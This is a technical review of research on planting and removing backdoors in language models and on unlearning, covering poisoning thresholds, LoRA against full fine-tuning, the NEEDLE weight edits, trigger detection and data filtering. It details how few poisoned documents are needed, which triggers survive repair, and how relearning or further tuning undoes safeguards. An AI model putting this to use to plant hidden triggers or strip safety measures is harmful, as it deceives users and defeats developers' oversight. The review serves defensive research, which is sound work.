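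An attacker needs little text to plant a backdoor. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model write gibberish in response to the trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

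Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant instead, large models are easier to poison, because a bigger dataset offers more places to add them.

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied across the three cases they tried. They did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

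### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors in three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, and then tuned the models on clean data. One trigger was a rare pair of letters and another was a fixed sentence. In their more realistic tests, the attacker knows the user's task but not the user's data, so the researchers planted the backdoor with a similar dataset. When the user's dataset was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, they used a different collection of film reviews.

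In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) reused these results to evaluate RoRA, their modified version of LoRA. The table shows attack success, which is how often test texts containing the rare letter pair got the attacker's chosen label. CR contains customer reviews, and the task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Task | Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
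| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | BERT | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| SST-2 | LLaMA | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| CR | BERT | 43.2% | 92.6% | 2.7% |
| CR | RoBERTa | 46.1% | 99.9% | 7.3% |
| CR | LLaMA | 99.6% | 100% | 4.4% |
| CoLA | BERT | 99.6% | 100% | 4.9% |
| CoLA | RoBERTa | 99.9% | 100% | 5.7% |
| CoLA | LLaMA | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

LoRA left the backdoor nearly intact in every test. Full fine-tuning helped on SST-2 but failed completely on CoLA. The sentence trigger gave similar results on SST-2, with attack success of 9–68% after full fine-tuning, 87–100% after LoRA and 10–17% after RoRA. On CoLA, the sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa after RoRA.

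The CoLA figures may exaggerate how much of the backdoor survived. Luong and Chen's target is label 0, which means "ungrammatical" in CoLA, and inserting a meaningless pair of letters can make a sentence ungrammatical. An unpoisoned model might therefore give the attacker's answer quite often. The main results include no attack success rate for such a model, so it's hard to say how often.

The comparison also favours RoRA somewhat, because Luong and Chen report the best of several runs for their own method but copied the figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning from Zhao and colleagues. This could matter for RoBERTa on SST-2, where RoRA leads full fine-tuning by only 7 points, but it can't plausibly explain a drop from 100% to 2%. A bigger limitation is that both groups planted their backdoors by further training a finished model. A backdoor learned during pre-training might be easier or harder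 to remove.

Full fine-tuning was even worse at removing the trigger when the attacker had the user's own training data. The sentence trigger then worked on LLaMA 99.7% of the time on SST-2, compared with 14.2% when the attacker had used other film reviews. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning overwrites less when the data haven't changed. This makes sense, because a model that already fits the data gets only small gradients from them.

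### How strong must the correction be?

Luong and Chen argue that whether a planted trigger survives LoRA tuning depends more on the strength and direction of the correction than on LoRA's low rank, which many researchers blame. A correction could cancel the trigger's effect, but the user would have to know which direction in the weights to cancel. It could also strengthen the evidence for the right answer until that evidence outweighs the trigger, and Luong and Chen calculate when this works.

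They analyse a linear classifier whose scores for an input x of length one are

(W_pre + sBA)x,

where W_pre is the poisoned matrix, BA is LoRA's correction and s = α/r is its scale. Let M be the correct label's score minus the score of the attacker's label when the trigger is present. The backdoor works if M is negative. Luong and Chen show that

M ≥ √2 × (s ρ_eff σ_Δ − ρ_bd σ_pre),

so M must be positive if s is greater than

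s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff)(σ_pre/σ_Δ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| σ_pre | Largest singular value of W_pre |
| σ_Δ | Largest singular value of BA, before scaling |
| ρ_bd | How hard W_pre pushes a triggered input towards the attacker's label, as a share of the most that σ_pre allows |
| ρ_cl | How hard BA pushes a clean input towards the correct label, as a share of the most that σ_Δ allows |
| ρ_tr | The most that adding the trigger can change BA's push, on the same scale as ρ_cl |
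| ρ_eff | ρ_cl − ρ_tr, which must be positive |

Suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.2 and σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ. Then

s* = (0.5/0.2) × 20 = 50.

A common setting of α = 32 and r = 16 gives s = 2. If σ_Δ is 1, the trigger's push is 0.5 × 20 = 10 and the correction's guaranteed push is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. At rank 16, the user would have to set α to 800 to reach the threshold.

The rank affects this formula only through s, which gets smaller as the rank increases if α stays fixed. With two labels, M depends only on the difference between two rows of the matrix, and a rank-1 correction can change that difference in any way. Low rank therefore cannot be the obstacle in this simple case.

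Luong and Chen's measurements of real networks fit the argument. Throughout BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular values of LoRA's corrections were far smaller than those of the pre-trained weights. When they increased s for a trained LoRA correction to LLaMA, attack success stayed near its maximum at first, then fell sharply. At s = 128, however, accuracy on clean inputs fell too.

The LLaMA result weakens another part of their explanation, the suggestion that LoRA's correction learns little about the task because the poisoned model already performs well. Before any tuning, BERT got 76% of SST-2 right, but LLaMA got 51%, about the same as guessing. LoRA therefore had nearly the whole task to learn in LLaMA, and the backdoor still worked 100% of the time.

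The proof covers only a linear classifier, while a real model has many layers with non-linear steps between them. Passing the threshold is also sufficient but not necessary to remove the backdoor, which may disappear at a smaller s. (The paper's assumptions mistakenly make ρ_bd a lower limit on the backdoor's strength, where the proof needs an upper limit.) A user can measure σ_pre and σ_Δ but not ρ_bd or ρ_tr without the trigger, so they can't check whether s has passed the threshold.

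### What RoRA changes

RoRA, short for regularised low-rank adaptation, tries to raise ρ_eff and σ_Δ without knowing the trigger. During training, it randomly drops about 10% of the pre-trained weights' contribution, so that the correction has to learn more of the task itself. It also adds a penalty proportional to

‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²,

where the columns of U and V are singular vectors of W_pre. This is meant to keep the correction away from directions that the trigger might use. It can do so only if U and V contain just some of the directions, because with all of them the penalty would simply shrink A and B.

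After training, RoRA multiplies the correction in the top three layers by s = σ_pre/σ_Δ, which makes it as strong as the pre-trained matrix. In the example above, s = 20, still short of the 50 needed. Rescaling passes the threshold only when ρ_eff exceeds ρ_bd, so the training changes must first improve the correction's direction.

The random dropping seems to account for most of the reduction in attack success. On SST-2 with the rare letter pair as the trigger, random dropping alone reduced attack success to 10% in RoBERTa and 23% in LLaMA. The penalty alone reduced it to 13% in RoBERTa and 77% in LLaMA. With the sentence trigger, the penalty alone left attack success above 90% in both models.

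RoRA had little effect on accuracy on clean inputs. With the rare letter pair on SST-2, it scored slightly higher than LoRA in BERT and RoBERTa and 2.2 points lower in LLaMA. But its results depended on the dropping rate. A rate of 5% left LLaMA's attack success at 54%, and a rate of 30% lowered clean accuracy to 89% and made the backdoor stronger again. Luong and Chen could measure attack success because they knew the trigger. A laboratory that didn't know it would notice the lost accuracy at 30% but not the surviving backdoor at 5%.

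RoRA also leaves W_pre as it was. If somebody later removes the correction or replaces it with one for another task, the backdoor returns.

### Learning a backdoor is a different problem

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* that LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning. They started with a clean BERT model and put triggers in 0.1–0.45% of the tuning data. On triggered test inputs, LoRA's accuracy was up to 30% better than full fine-tuning's on tasks such as SST-2, though about the same on CoLA. This experiment tested whether a model learns a backdoor during tuning, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested whether tuning removes a backdoor that the model already has.

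The two findings fit together if LoRA simply keeps a model closer to where it started. Let b be the trigger's effect on the score before tuning and t the effect towards which tuning moves it. If tuning covers a fraction k of the distance, the effect afterwards is

(1 − k)b + kt.

Suppose LoRA moves a trigger's effect 20% of the way from its starting value to the value the tuning data would teach, and full fine-tuning moves it 70% of the way. If a clean model starts at 0 and is tuned on poisoned data that would teach an effect of 10, LoRA ends at 2 and full fine-tuning at 7. If a poisoned model starts at 10 and is tuned on data that would bring the effect to 0, LoRA ends at 8 and full fine-tuning at 3. Because LoRA changes the effect less, a clean model picks up less of a backdoor from poisoned data, but a poisoned model also keeps more of the backdoor it already has.

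Liang and colleagues offer a more formal explanation based on very wide networks, where a low-rank correction leaves fewer directions in which training can respond to a trigger. As this predicts, LoRA was more vulnerable to backdoors at higher ranks. But it was also more vulnerable to randomly flipped labels at low ranks, so choosing the lowest possible rank doesn't protect against both problems. The effect of rank is a little uncertain because Liang and colleagues trained high-rank LoRA with one-tenth the learning rate they used for low-rank LoRA.

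LoRA also gives only limited protection against new backdoors. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into Qwen3-8B. With LoRA, some backdoors failed to take hold at a very low learning rate, but attack success reached 100% at higher rates. A laboratory that suspects its tuning data contains a backdoor should therefore not count on LoRA to keep it out.

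### Tests on newer language models

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and choosing between two labels is much simpler than writing text. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested two newer models with 4 billion parameters each. They used LoRA to plant six backdoors in each model. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a secret key into code. The table shows average attack success after different repairs.

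| Repair | Must the user know the trigger? | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Tuning on clean instructions | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Tuning on clean answers to triggered instructions | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE, a direct edit of the weights | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Tuning on clean instructions left about two-thirds of the attack success, though the result varied widely between backdoors, with a standard deviation of over 40 points. These averages show that clean tuning remains unreliable on newer models, but they do not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. CROW, another method that does not need the trigger, lowered attack success to 5% on Gemma but reduced the model's performance on ordinary tasks by 15%. On Qwen, it left attack success at 63%.

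Even knowing the trigger was not always enough to remove the backdoor. Tuning on clean answers to triggered instructions cut attack success to 1% or less for the insult and refusal backdoors, but the code backdoor still worked 84–92% of the time. This is probably because the tuning data were mostly general instructions, so the model did not learn to ignore the trigger in requests for code. A user who writes triggered examples should therefore include the kinds of request that the backdoor affects.

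NEEDLE cancels the trigger's effect directly. Like Gupta and colleagues' work on sycophancy, it uses the difference between two averages of the model's features, here with and without the trigger, to find a direction b of length one. In its simplest form, the edit to a matrix W is

W_new = W − b(bᵀW),

which stops the matrix from writing anything along b. In one test on Gemma, this simple edit also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 14 points, because b overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse them. NEEDLE protects four refusal directions, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

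This result supports Luong and Chen's view of rank. The simple edit changes each matrix by a rank-1 matrix, and NEEDLE's full edit has rank at most 5, so even rank-8 LoRA could represent such a change. Clean tuning fails to find it because the data contain no information about b.

A defender who does not know the trigger can try to supply some of this information indirectly. Huang and colleagues planted a second, known backdoor in a poisoned model and then trained the model to ignore the second trigger, hoping that this would also remove the original backdoor. They ran 115 experiments on agents, which are models that use tools such as e-mail and banking software. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action.

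Unlearning the second backdoor then removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors. When the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. A model they examined behaved normally but still had traces of the original trigger in its middle layers. They did not tune comparable models on clean data alone, so some of the 56% may be ordinary forgetting. All the experiments also used one model, with backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

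Tuning on clean data does sometimes remove a backdoor. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), tuning on harmless programming tasks removed backdoors even though the data never contradicted the trigger. In a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, however, backdoors survived safety training. One possible reason for the difference is that the 2025 attack required the model to reproduce a long sequence exactly, while Hubinger and colleagues looked for a short phrase or insecure code. If a model gets each of 100 tokens right with probability 0.99, it reproduces the whole sequence only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so slight forgetting can break a long sequence and leave a short phrase intact.

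### Using persistence to detect triggers

Zhao and colleagues use the persistence of backdoors to detect triggered texts. They copy the poisoned model and tune the copy on the user's data with random labels, changing only a few parameters. The copy learns nothing useful about ordinary texts, so with two possible labels its confidence on them stays near 50%. But the planted link between the trigger and its label survives, so the copy still classifies triggered texts with high confidence. The user runs both models and holds back any text for which the copy's confidence is above 70%.

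With LoRA-tuned LLaMA on SST-2, this filter reduced attack success from 100% to 0% for both the rare letter pair and the fixed sentence. It was less effective against a trigger based on sentence structure, where attack success fell from 71% to 29%. It also held back some harmless texts, which lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

The hospital laboratory could use this method without knowing the planted phrase, and a person could read the reports it holds back. But the method works only if the trigger makes the model unusually confident. An attacker who expected the filter might plant a weaker link between the trigger and the output. A model that writes free text also has no single confidence score to check.

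## Can light tuning add missing knowledge or remove unwanted knowledge?

Light tuning, meaning LoRA and similar methods that leave the original weights frozen, can add a modest number of facts and strengthen a weak skill, though the model often loses some of what it already knew. It is much worse at removing knowledge. Unlearning methods can usually stop a model from giving an answer, but in most tests the knowledge was still in the weights.

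How hard it is to add knowledge depends on what went wrong in pre-training. The training text may have lacked a fact, presented it in a form that lets the model recite it but not answer questions about it, or contained too little of a whole language or skill.

### Facts a model has stored but cannot use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing every sentence from about 50 templates, and pre-trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had been trained on the second half's biographies but not on any questions about them.

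In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order. After 540 passes through the biographies, the model predicted the six attributes in the text with over 99% accuracy, but after fine-tuning it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which always appeared right after the name.

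No tuning method solved the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li tried full fine-tuning with several learning rates, and LoRA with ranks from 2 to 32 on two of the attention matrices and up to 128 on the embedding layer (which turns tokens into vectors). Full fine-tuning learned the answers about the first half almost perfectly but could not answer questions about the rest. LoRA generally did slightly better. They did not use LoRA on the MLP layers, where it often works best, but full fine-tuning changed those layers too and still failed. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes.

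Changing the pre-training text worked much better. The number of training steps was the same in every row of this table.

| Pre-training text for each person | Correct answers about the second half |
| --- | --- |
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, random order | 4.4% |
| Five differently worded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
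| Five differently worded biographies, random order | 96.6% |
| One biography, fixed order, with questions about the first half mixed into pre-training | 86.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the model's features at different points in a biography. In the basic version, a probe could hardly predict the employer until just before the text named it. With five varied biographies per person, a probe could predict it almost perfectly right after the person's name. The basic model had evidently linked the employer to the preceding birth date, city and university rather than to the name. A question supplies only the name, so a prompt that first gets the model to recite the whole biography might work better than a direct question.

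This problem is probably milder in real models. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy for people with one randomly ordered biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. Adding books and Wikipedia articles did not have this effect, so the extra text has to resemble the text that contains the facts. The problem therefore probably doesn't affect knowledge of a disease that many articles describe in the usual way, but it may affect knowledge of one that appears only in a single table copied word for word across the web.

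### Facts a model has never seen

In 2024, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied what happens when fine-tuning introduces new facts, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different prompts and sampled many answers. If none was right, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

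The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on other questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. After 50 passes, it had learned all of them but was worse at recalling what it knew before. When the training data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the model had always answered correctly before training fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

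Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results with a linear equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

Here k is the share of all training examples that are known facts the model has fitted, and u is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose half of the examples are unknown. If training stops when the model has fitted all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones, k is 0.5 and u is 0.05, which gives an accuracy of 40.1%. If training continues until the model has fitted everything, accuracy falls to 36.4%. Stopping early helps a user whose data contain new facts by accident, but not someone who wants the model to learn them.

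LoRA involves a similar trade-off. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina et al., 2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts with a rank-1 adapter on its MLP layers. The model learned 98% of the 3,000 facts in ten passes, but the test was easy because it reused the training questions.

After the model learned just ten new facts, 24.5% of its answers across a pool of 21,036 questions became less reliable, and 2.1% became more reliable. Adding one already known fact for each new one reduced the share that became less reliable to 18.1%, and adding one paraphrase of each new question reduced it to 15.4%. With ten known facts for each new one, however, the model learned only 48% of the 3,000 new facts in the same number of passes.

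The tuned models were also less likely to decline to answer, and when the training data overrepresented some answers, the models tended to give those answers to other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a similar finding, that the words in newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Pletenev and colleagues did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether LoRA causes more of this damage.

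How the user writes the training data matters too. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters on 15 recent research papers and had a language model grade the adapted models' answers to questions about those papers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average grade was 3.2 after training on the original text, 5.9 with questions and answers generated from it, and 6.8 with a mixture of the original, summaries, rewritten versions and questions. The mixture had about four times as many tokens as the original text, but the questions and answers had only about one and a half times as many. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied wording makes facts easier to retrieve, although training on questions also prepares a model for the form of the test.

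Back and colleagues found that even a well-trained adapter was a poor substitute for having the text available when they compared the two on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents.

| Source of the information | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model only | 32.0% | 26.1% |
| LoRA adapter | 42.4% | 44.1% |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 63.8% | 64.5% |
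| Full text in the prompt | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| LoRA adapter and full text in the prompt | 64.1% | 67.5% |

Adding a single adapter to the full text lowered the score for both models. A version that split the document among several adapters and merged the three most relevant ones raised Qwen's score to 76.3% but left Llama's slightly lower. (The study's scores for a single adapter with retrieved passages are identical to those for the adapter alone with all four models tested, which looks like a copying error.)

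An adapter's main advantage is speed, because the model does not have to reread the document for every question. An adapter can also be quick to make. *Latent Merger* (2026) describes networks that turn a document into a LoRA adapter in one pass, without a separate training run. However, adapters are difficult to combine. When Back and colleagues merged up to five, all relevant to the question, the answers got worse with each one they added. If the hospital laboratory needs its language model to apply a single new grading scheme, it is better off putting the scheme in the prompt. An adapter starts to make sense if staff ask thousands of questions about the same long guideline and can accept lower accuracy.

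### Languages and skills with too little data

A language is harder to add than a list of facts because the model must learn vocabulary, grammar and how to use both. In *LLiMba*, Ballore (2026) taught Qwen2.5-3B Sardinian, a language with about a million speakers, from 11.5 million tokens of text. Ballore used full fine-tuning for this stage because Biderman and colleagues had found that LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning when the new material is far from the pre-training data. This stage took about five and a half hours on one consumer graphics card.

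Ballore then compared several ways of training the resulting model on instructions and translations. For translation from English, the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 17.3 after the first stage, 21.0 after further full fine-tuning and 28.5 with a rank-256 variant of LoRA. An ordinary rank-64 adapter retained fewer facts from the training data than the higher-rank adapters and confidently made up more answers. Every version, however, made up answers about things it had not been taught.

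This result is encouraging for LoRA, but it doesn't show that LoRA can teach a language, because the model had already learned Sardinian through full fine-tuning. The comparison between methods is also uncertain, because Ballore ran each method once and tried only one learning rate for each. The rate was lower for full fine-tuning than for the rank-256 adapter, but LoRA normally needs a higher rate, so it is hard to tell whether either method performed as well as it could.

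In *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026), Srivastava, Dag and colleagues used LoRA and related methods for the language stage itself, training adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on text in up to 200 languages. The adapted models assigned higher probability to reference translations, though this measure doesn't test whether they can produce a correct translation. Languages with little data gained the most, even though the training mix gave them no extra weight. But reading comprehension consistently got worse. An adapter can evidently improve a model's prediction of text in a language without improving its ability to answer questions in that language.

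Srivastava and colleagues tested ranks from 2 to 64 across ten languages and found that rank 2 gave the best overall results. This seems to contradict Ballore's finding that higher ranks help, but the two studies trained on different material and measured different abilities, and Srivastava and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank. I would not choose a rank for a new language based on either study alone.

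The trade-off between learning and forgetting also appears outside language. *Mellow* (2025) describes a small model that learned to reason about sound. Fully fine-tuning its language component generally worked better on audio tasks than using LoRA, but only the LoRA version could still answer questions such as what colour the sky is.

### What unlearning optimises

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour. The user supplies a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. A common objective, called gradient difference, is to minimise

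L = −L_forget + αL_retain,

where L_forget and L_retain are the model's prediction losses on the two sets and α controls how strongly training protects the retained knowledge. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set.

Suppose the laboratory's language model has memorised a patient's year of birth from a leaked report and gives it a probability of 0.9. The loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Training that lowers the probability to 0.01 raises the loss to 4.61, which counts as successful unlearning by this measure. The measure depends only on the model's output, so the loss would rise whether training erased the year from the weights or only blocked the model from using it.

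Other unlearning objectives can also make knowledge inaccessible without erasing it. Some train the model to say that it doesn't know, or to spread its probability evenly over all possible answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the network's internal features for unwanted topics in a random direction while keeping other features close to their original values.

A simplified model shows why training might prefer to hide facts. Suppose a network stores 785 facts, each with two possible answers. Let vᵢ be 1 if the first answer to question i is correct and −1 if the second is. The score for the first answer is

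gvᵢ,

where g is a single number, shared by all the questions, that controls how strongly the network uses its stored facts. At first g is 1, and the network answers everything correctly.

Unlearning can bring every score to zero by erasing each vᵢ or by setting g to zero. Each vᵢ affects one question, but g affects all 785, so at the start the gradient for g is 785 times as large as the gradient for any vᵢ. If training takes very small steps, every vᵢ is still more than 99.9% of its original size when g reaches zero. The network's answers now show no knowledge of the facts, yet all the facts are intact. Retraining the network on some of the facts would raise g again and bring back the rest.

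### Testing whether knowledge is gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test for this difference. They define removal in terms of mutual information. If Y is the correct answer to a question, θ is the model's original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should contain no information about whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

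Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by experiment. They collected facts where knowing some does not help a person guess the others, and divided them into five equal parts. After making the model unlearn all of them, they retrained it on four parts and tested it on the fifth. The retraining data did not contain the fifth part, so correct answers about it must come from information still in the weights.

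Deeb and Roger express the result as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. With Llama 3 8B, the rate was at least 88% for facts from pre-training, whether the unlearning method was gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. Even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the unlearned facts about historical dates.

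Facts that Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. They taught the model random birthdays and then made it unlearn them. RMU again left a high recovery rate, but the other two methods brought it below 35%. That is close to complete removal, because a model guessing among the four answer options would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 28% if the original model scored 90%.

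This difference is a reason for caution about the backdoor experiments in which researchers planted a trigger by fine-tuning a finished model. If backdoors behave like facts, a backdoor learned during pre-training could be harder to remove than those results suggest.

LoRA does not seem to avoid the problem. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) examined which directions in a model's features change during unlearning and which recover when the model is trained on the unwanted material again. The strongest directions changed the most and recovered the most. This held for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at ranks 8 to 64, under four unlearning objectives.

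LoRA can still be the better choice for practical reasons. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that using full fine-tuning to train a text-and-image model to say "I don't know" nearly destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to keep, while LoRA did much less damage. *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, found that LoRA saved memory and reduced the computing resources needed to add a term that kept training stable for longer.

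LoRA may also help unlearning survive quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a change from 0.52 to 0.54 disappears because both become 0.5, while a change from 0.52 to 0.58 survives as 0.6. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues that full fine-tuning often makes changes too small to survive rounding, and that LoRA can concentrate unlearning into larger ones. Surviving quantization doesn't show that the knowledge was erased, because a change that only blocks the answer can survive too.

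Whether it matters that knowledge remains in the weights depends on why the user wants it removed. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) uses rank-16 LoRA to make models stop suggesting outdated programming commands. A programmer who gets the current command has no reason to care whether the old one is still in the weights, but it matters a great deal whether a patient's private data is still there.

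### Starting from fresh weights

Training a model to behave as if it had never learned something does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues pre-trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

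A second model, starting from random weights, was trained to copy the same English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The two copies had the same teacher and behaved alike, so the difference in how fast they picked up Korean must have come from their starting weights.

In practice, nobody has a model that never saw the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress the unwanted ability, then trained a fresh model on the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh model learned what its teacher still did but received little information about the suppressed ability. When a user tunes a poisoned model on clean data, the same lack of information protects the backdoor already in the weights. In distillation it helps the user, because the fresh weights contain no unwanted ability to preserve.

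Distillation into a fresh model is not light tuning, and it costs far more. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model instead of discarding it. They set the new starting weights to

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to replace. They then repaired the damaged model by distillation. A larger α made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but required more training. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing cost.

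That result comes from small models that learned Korean or arithmetic. The method also slowed relearning on Gemma-2-2B, in tests with questions about hazardous biology and computer security, but it lowered general knowledge scores by nearly 5%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the repaired model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pre-training did.

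A model tuned with LoRA is like the formerly bilingual model. The adapter can learn to copy a clean model's answers, but the base weights that learned the unwanted material remain unchanged.

### Adapters that anyone can remove

With LoRA, the original weights are often still available, because many developers distribute the trained matrices A and B as a small file separate from the model. Anyone who has both files can load the model without the adapter and get the original back exactly. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025) describes research on "forget adapters" that users can swap in and out over a frozen model, which is convenient for testing but makes the removal of knowledge optional.

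Being able to remove an adapter is an advantage for added knowledge, because the laboratory can delete the old adapter and train a new one if its guideline changes. For removed knowledge, the protection depends on who holds the weights. A hospital that runs the model on its own server can make sure that staff reach only the adapted version. It can't do the same for a model it gives away, or for one whose original weights anyone can download.

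Merging the adapter into the model solves only part of this problem. The user adds the adapter's correction to the original weights and distributes only the result, so the recipient has no separate adapter to delete and, if the original model was private, cannot simply go back to it. But the merged model gives the same answers as the original with its adapter attached, apart from small rounding differences. If the adapter blocked an answer without erasing the knowledge behind it, the merged model does the same.

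The low rank of the change also doesn't establish whether the knowledge was removed. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix leaves its response unchanged along at least 4,080 independent input directions, so it is plausible that much of the old knowledge survives. Yet NEEDLE's edits, with a rank of at most 5, stopped most planted backdoors from working. To test a particular merged model, the laboratory would have to retrain it on some of the unlearned facts and ask about the others, as Deeb and Roger did. A high recovery rate would show that the knowledge is still there, but a low rate would be weaker evidence that it is gone, since each fact might have been hidden in a different way.

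## When does repairing the training data work better than repairing the model?

Repairing the training data works better when the defect is knowledge that the developer can recognise before training and that nobody should be able to restore afterwards. It is less reliably better for unwanted behaviour, because a model trained without bad examples can be harder to correct later. Developers can also repair only the next model this way. A user who already has the current model can at most approximate the repair by continuing its pre-training on corrected text.

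### Keeping knowledge out of a model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning one subject, an area of biology that is fairly harmless in itself but stands in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with documents on the subject and some without.

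Their filter began with a list of terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strict version deleted every flagged document. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of pre-training and classified nearly half of them as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. The models trained on filtered data did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

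O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, a repair for finished models. Circuit breaking trains LoRA modules to push the model's features for unwanted text away from their original directions while leaving other features alone. Before further training, the two methods worked about equally well. The filtered models then resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the unwanted subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Even tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, so a user could remove that safeguard by accident. The same tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the unwanted subject.

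This resistance has limits. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could use more computing time. They expect collecting good training data to be the harder part.

Filtering also failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the summary of a specific paper, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included that summary. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the summary, so the two methods complemented each other. However, no combination withstood further training together with a prompt that supplied the information. This weakness is useful to ordinary users, because retrieval can restore harmless knowledge that a filter removed by mistake.

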